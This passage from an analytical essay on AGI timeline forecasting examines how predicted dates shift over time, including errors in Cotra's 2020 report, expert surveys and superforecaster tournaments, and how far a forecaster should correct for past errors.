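| 3 | year 10.1 | year 11.5 | year 14.9 |
| 7 | year 11.6 | year 16.0 | year 22.2 |
| 10 | year 14.0 | year 19.6 | year 27.5 |

With a sigma of 1.5, after seven years the median is 15 years away, further off than when she started. Under Gott's rule, the median date moves two years later every year.

With a sigma of 1, seven years without AGI move the median date six years later but raise the chance of AGI within the next ten years only from 50% to 53%. With a sigma of 0.5 that chance rises to 81%, and with a sigma of 1.5 it falls to 39%.

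A predicted date that keeps moving later therefore doesn't by itself show that the forecaster was too optimistic. The forecaster with a sigma of 1 gave AGI a 36% chance of arriving in those seven years, and if it had, her date would not have moved later. People who look back at old AGI forecasts see only the cases in which AGI didn't arrive.

The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should narrow its forecast on average, but that evidence for a later date might widen it. The remaining probability would then be spread over more years in the right tail, where computing power and staff also grow more slowly.

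Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI slipped from 2028 to the end of 2030. If his April forecast was a lognormal with a median in mid-2028 and a sigma of 1, nine months without AGI would have moved the median back by about four months. The actual slip was about two and a half years, so most of it came from changes in his evidence and model rather than from time passing without AGI.

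The evidence at the time did point to a later date. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the move from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027.

The slip then reversed. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and even Kokotajlo gave AI only a 50% chance of surpassing the best human AI researchers before 2029. Lifland and colleagues reported that by November the AI speed-up implied by METR's estimate was five months ahead of the scenario, and the group expected AI to surpass those researchers during 2027.

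The passing of time without AGI can only push a median later, so forecasters who move their dates earlier must be responding to something they have learned. Ord's Forethought essay reproduces a graph of Metaculus forecasts in which the average wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years, which moved the forecast date about 40 years earlier. Ord also notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. Erdil's median for the automation of remote work was about 2063 in 2023 and is now 2045.

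A large move towards earlier dates suggests that the old dates were too late, but doesn't prove it, because the forecasters could have overreacted. Forecasts of events that have since happened are a better test.

### The error in Cotra's 2020 report

Cotra's report put the median in the early 2050s. According to the February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, this was about twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so that judgment compares her date with today's forecasts, but her inputs can be checked against what happened.

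She was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her main mistake was assuming that better algorithms would make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, when the real figure was about 3. On a log scale, this error accounts for roughly three quarters of her underestimate of how fast effective computation would grow. Her smaller errors also made her estimate too low. For example, she ignored the possibility that companies would train models for longer.

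Cotra had based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, which won a 2012 image-recognition contest, halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark and that an AI that transforms the world might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

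People give reasons like these for expecting unnamed obstacles, and here they made the forecast worse. If she had kept the unadjusted figure, her error on algorithms would have been about a third smaller on a log scale. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. It is slow on easy tasks like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and fast at the frontier.

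Cotra warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other and that some readers would prefer to adjust it the other way. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Yudkowsky had also expected AGI before Cotra's date, partly because he thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find a better method first. No replacement has appeared, and existing methods have instead improved faster than Cotra assumed. His argument had allowed for either possibility, so he was right about the direction of the error without knowing its cause.

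### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry. Alexander graded the answers in 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late, including folding laundry, phone banking and the video game Angry Birds. The experts had correctly forecast 2023 for the essay. Only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range.

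Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with mostly different respondents. This time, nine milestones came early and none came late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five of the milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

The count of nine early milestones and none late exaggerates the bias. The earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. The misses outside the experts' ranges are better evidence. If the ranges had been accurate, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have come before their 10% date, but eight already had.

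Three of the nine early milestones had happened before the survey began. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median answer in 2022 was that AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they were asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later.

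Honest updating could produce that slide. Most of the 2016 dates were about ten years away, and if a lognormal forecast has a median of 10 years and a sigma of 0.8, its median also moves three years later when six years pass without the event. But honest updating can't explain why the date for poker moved eight years later after AI had already won.

The researchers' forecasts of AI that can do every task have moved both ways.

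| Survey | Median year for high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's poll, first published in 2014 | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled different people in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Grace's surveys used the same wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in the year after ChatGPT, the median moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

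The largest error was in mathematics. In 2016 the median expert expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. By 2022 the median forecast was 2037. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software verified.

### Capability, revenue and usefulness

Forecasters with better track records have also underestimated the pace of AI progress in mathematics. In 2022 a tournament gathered predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* graded the first 38 questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, including the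 Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the actual result an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave it 24.6%.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but they removed 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against a forecast of $4.50. Both technologies depend on building expensive plants. Their delays fit the idea that unforeseen factors mostly cause delay, but the AI benchmark results don't.

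In 2023, Erdil described his median view of the future in *AI Timelines*, saying that AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in five years and that individual AI companies might have revenues of around $30 billion a year in ten. AI won gold in less than two years. By the end of 2025, about two years into the ten, OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, two thirds of Erdil's figure. Growth of 50% over the next year would bring it to $30 billion, and the revenue of the three companies in the next survey had just grown nearly fivefold.

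Erdil's error doesn't refute his date for AGI, because he had said that AI could win the gold medal and still be unable to do an ordinary engineer's job. Readers who later added reviews to the dialogue also thought Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades forecasts that 421 people made around the end of 2024. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were unusually bullish. Their median forecasts, and some others from the past few years, compare with outcomes as follows.

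| What people forecast | Forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | right |
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering, end of 2025 (skilled people score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | right |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | too fast |
| Cybench, hacking contests, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | too slow |
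| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too slow |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% | too fast |
| Task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, end of 2026 (expert panel) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | too slow |

The revenue error was partly due to an old starting figure. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but it was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even if forecasters had tripled the correct figure, they would have reached only $19 billion. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel. METR published a measurement within the range of the panel's year-end forecasts before it had finished answering.

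The direction of Cotra's errors also changed over time. In *AI Timelines*, she said that the language-model products she had expected in 2021 had arrived in 2023, which she took as evidence that making things work is slow and painful. In a later review of the dialogue, she wrote that performance on software tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. She had thought new benchmarks would last two to three years, but they seemed likely to last one to one and a half. Real-world use seemed to be following with a moderate lag.

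For 2025 she made the opposite errors. She reported on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she had predicted would be $17 billion for the three companies.

Her 2026 forecasts were too slow again. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she estimated in August that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted in January. AI had advanced much faster than she expected in mathematics, but was roughly on schedule at organising a party and making short films. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she blamed on poor reliability and judgement. She cautioned that her milestones were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

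People who run AI companies have tended to err the other way, expecting progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, four of which failed because the event came too late or hasn't come. They include Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The website collects the loudest public predictions, so its list would lean too optimistic even if typical forecasters didn't. Todd, who scored a broader group over 18 months, found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Events they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most.

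Some independent researchers also expected progress too soon. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with AI perhaps succeeding half the time at eight-hour software tasks by August. AI had not reached that level by then, and METR's later estimates suggest that it did so roughly half a year after that.

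Accuracy on these short-run questions doesn't show whose AGI date to trust. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected AI to outperform people at everything by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. Erdil and Lifland largely disagree about how much can be inferred about AGI from benchmark scores, and better forecasts of the scores can't settle that.

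### How far to correct for past errors

Since 2022, forecasts of AI's measured abilities have more often been too slow than too fast. These errors give a forecaster less reason to move her own median earlier than their number suggests, because many of them share causes. ChatGPT alone met five of the nine milestones in the 2022 survey that were met earlier than forecast. Growth in computing power and better training methods are behind nearly all the others, as well as the Olympiad result and the revenue.

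If n errors each have a correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent errors. Nine errors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8.

Suppose these nine errors suggest, on average, that things take half as long as people forecast. On a natural-log scale the average error is 0.69. The forecaster should apply only part of it, because some of it may be luck. If she thought beforehand that a shared bias would typically be about 0.5 in either direction, and single errors typically differ from that bias by 0.7, the part to apply is

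0.5² / (0.5² + 0.7²/k),

where k is the number of independent errors. The table applies this to a median of 15 years with a sigma of 1.

| Independent errors | Part to apply | Divide the median by | New median | Ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 15 years | 34% |
| 1 | 34% | 1.26 | 11.9 years | 43% |
| 1.8 | 48% | 1.4 | 10.8 years | 47% |
| 9 | 82% | 1.77 | 8.5 years | 56% |

The correction is still a substantial 13 percentage points, but a forecaster who simply halved her median would raise her ten-year chance by twice as much, to 61%. Nine equally correlated errors in the other direction would multiply her median by 1.4 and lower her ten-year chance to 23%. The figures for bias and spread are judgements, and someone who thinks a shared bias is less likely should correct less.

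She has two reasons to correct her median by less than the table suggests. The errors were in forecasts of benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, and AGI also needs the reliability and judgement that AI still lacked when Cotra scored her wedding prediction. If only half of the bias carries over to AGI, she should divide the median by about 1.18, which gives a ten-year chance of 41%.

Forecasters may also have made the correction already. The 2023 survey's respondents answered after ChatGPT's release, and Lifland and colleagues moved their dates in November because of METR's estimate. Shortening these forecasts again would count the same surprises twice. The correction suits forecasts made before the surprises and not revised since. A forecaster who starts from an AI executive's date should probably move it later, since Todd's comparison suggests that the actual wait is one to three times as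 long as executives predict.

The direction of the errors has also changed before. Forecasters' dates were too early in the 1960s, early about as often as late in 2016, and too late in 2022. Someone who had learned from the first fifty years of AI forecasts would have moved her dates later just before AI began to advance faster than forecast. This record supports widening a forecast more firmly than it supports moving it earlier or later.
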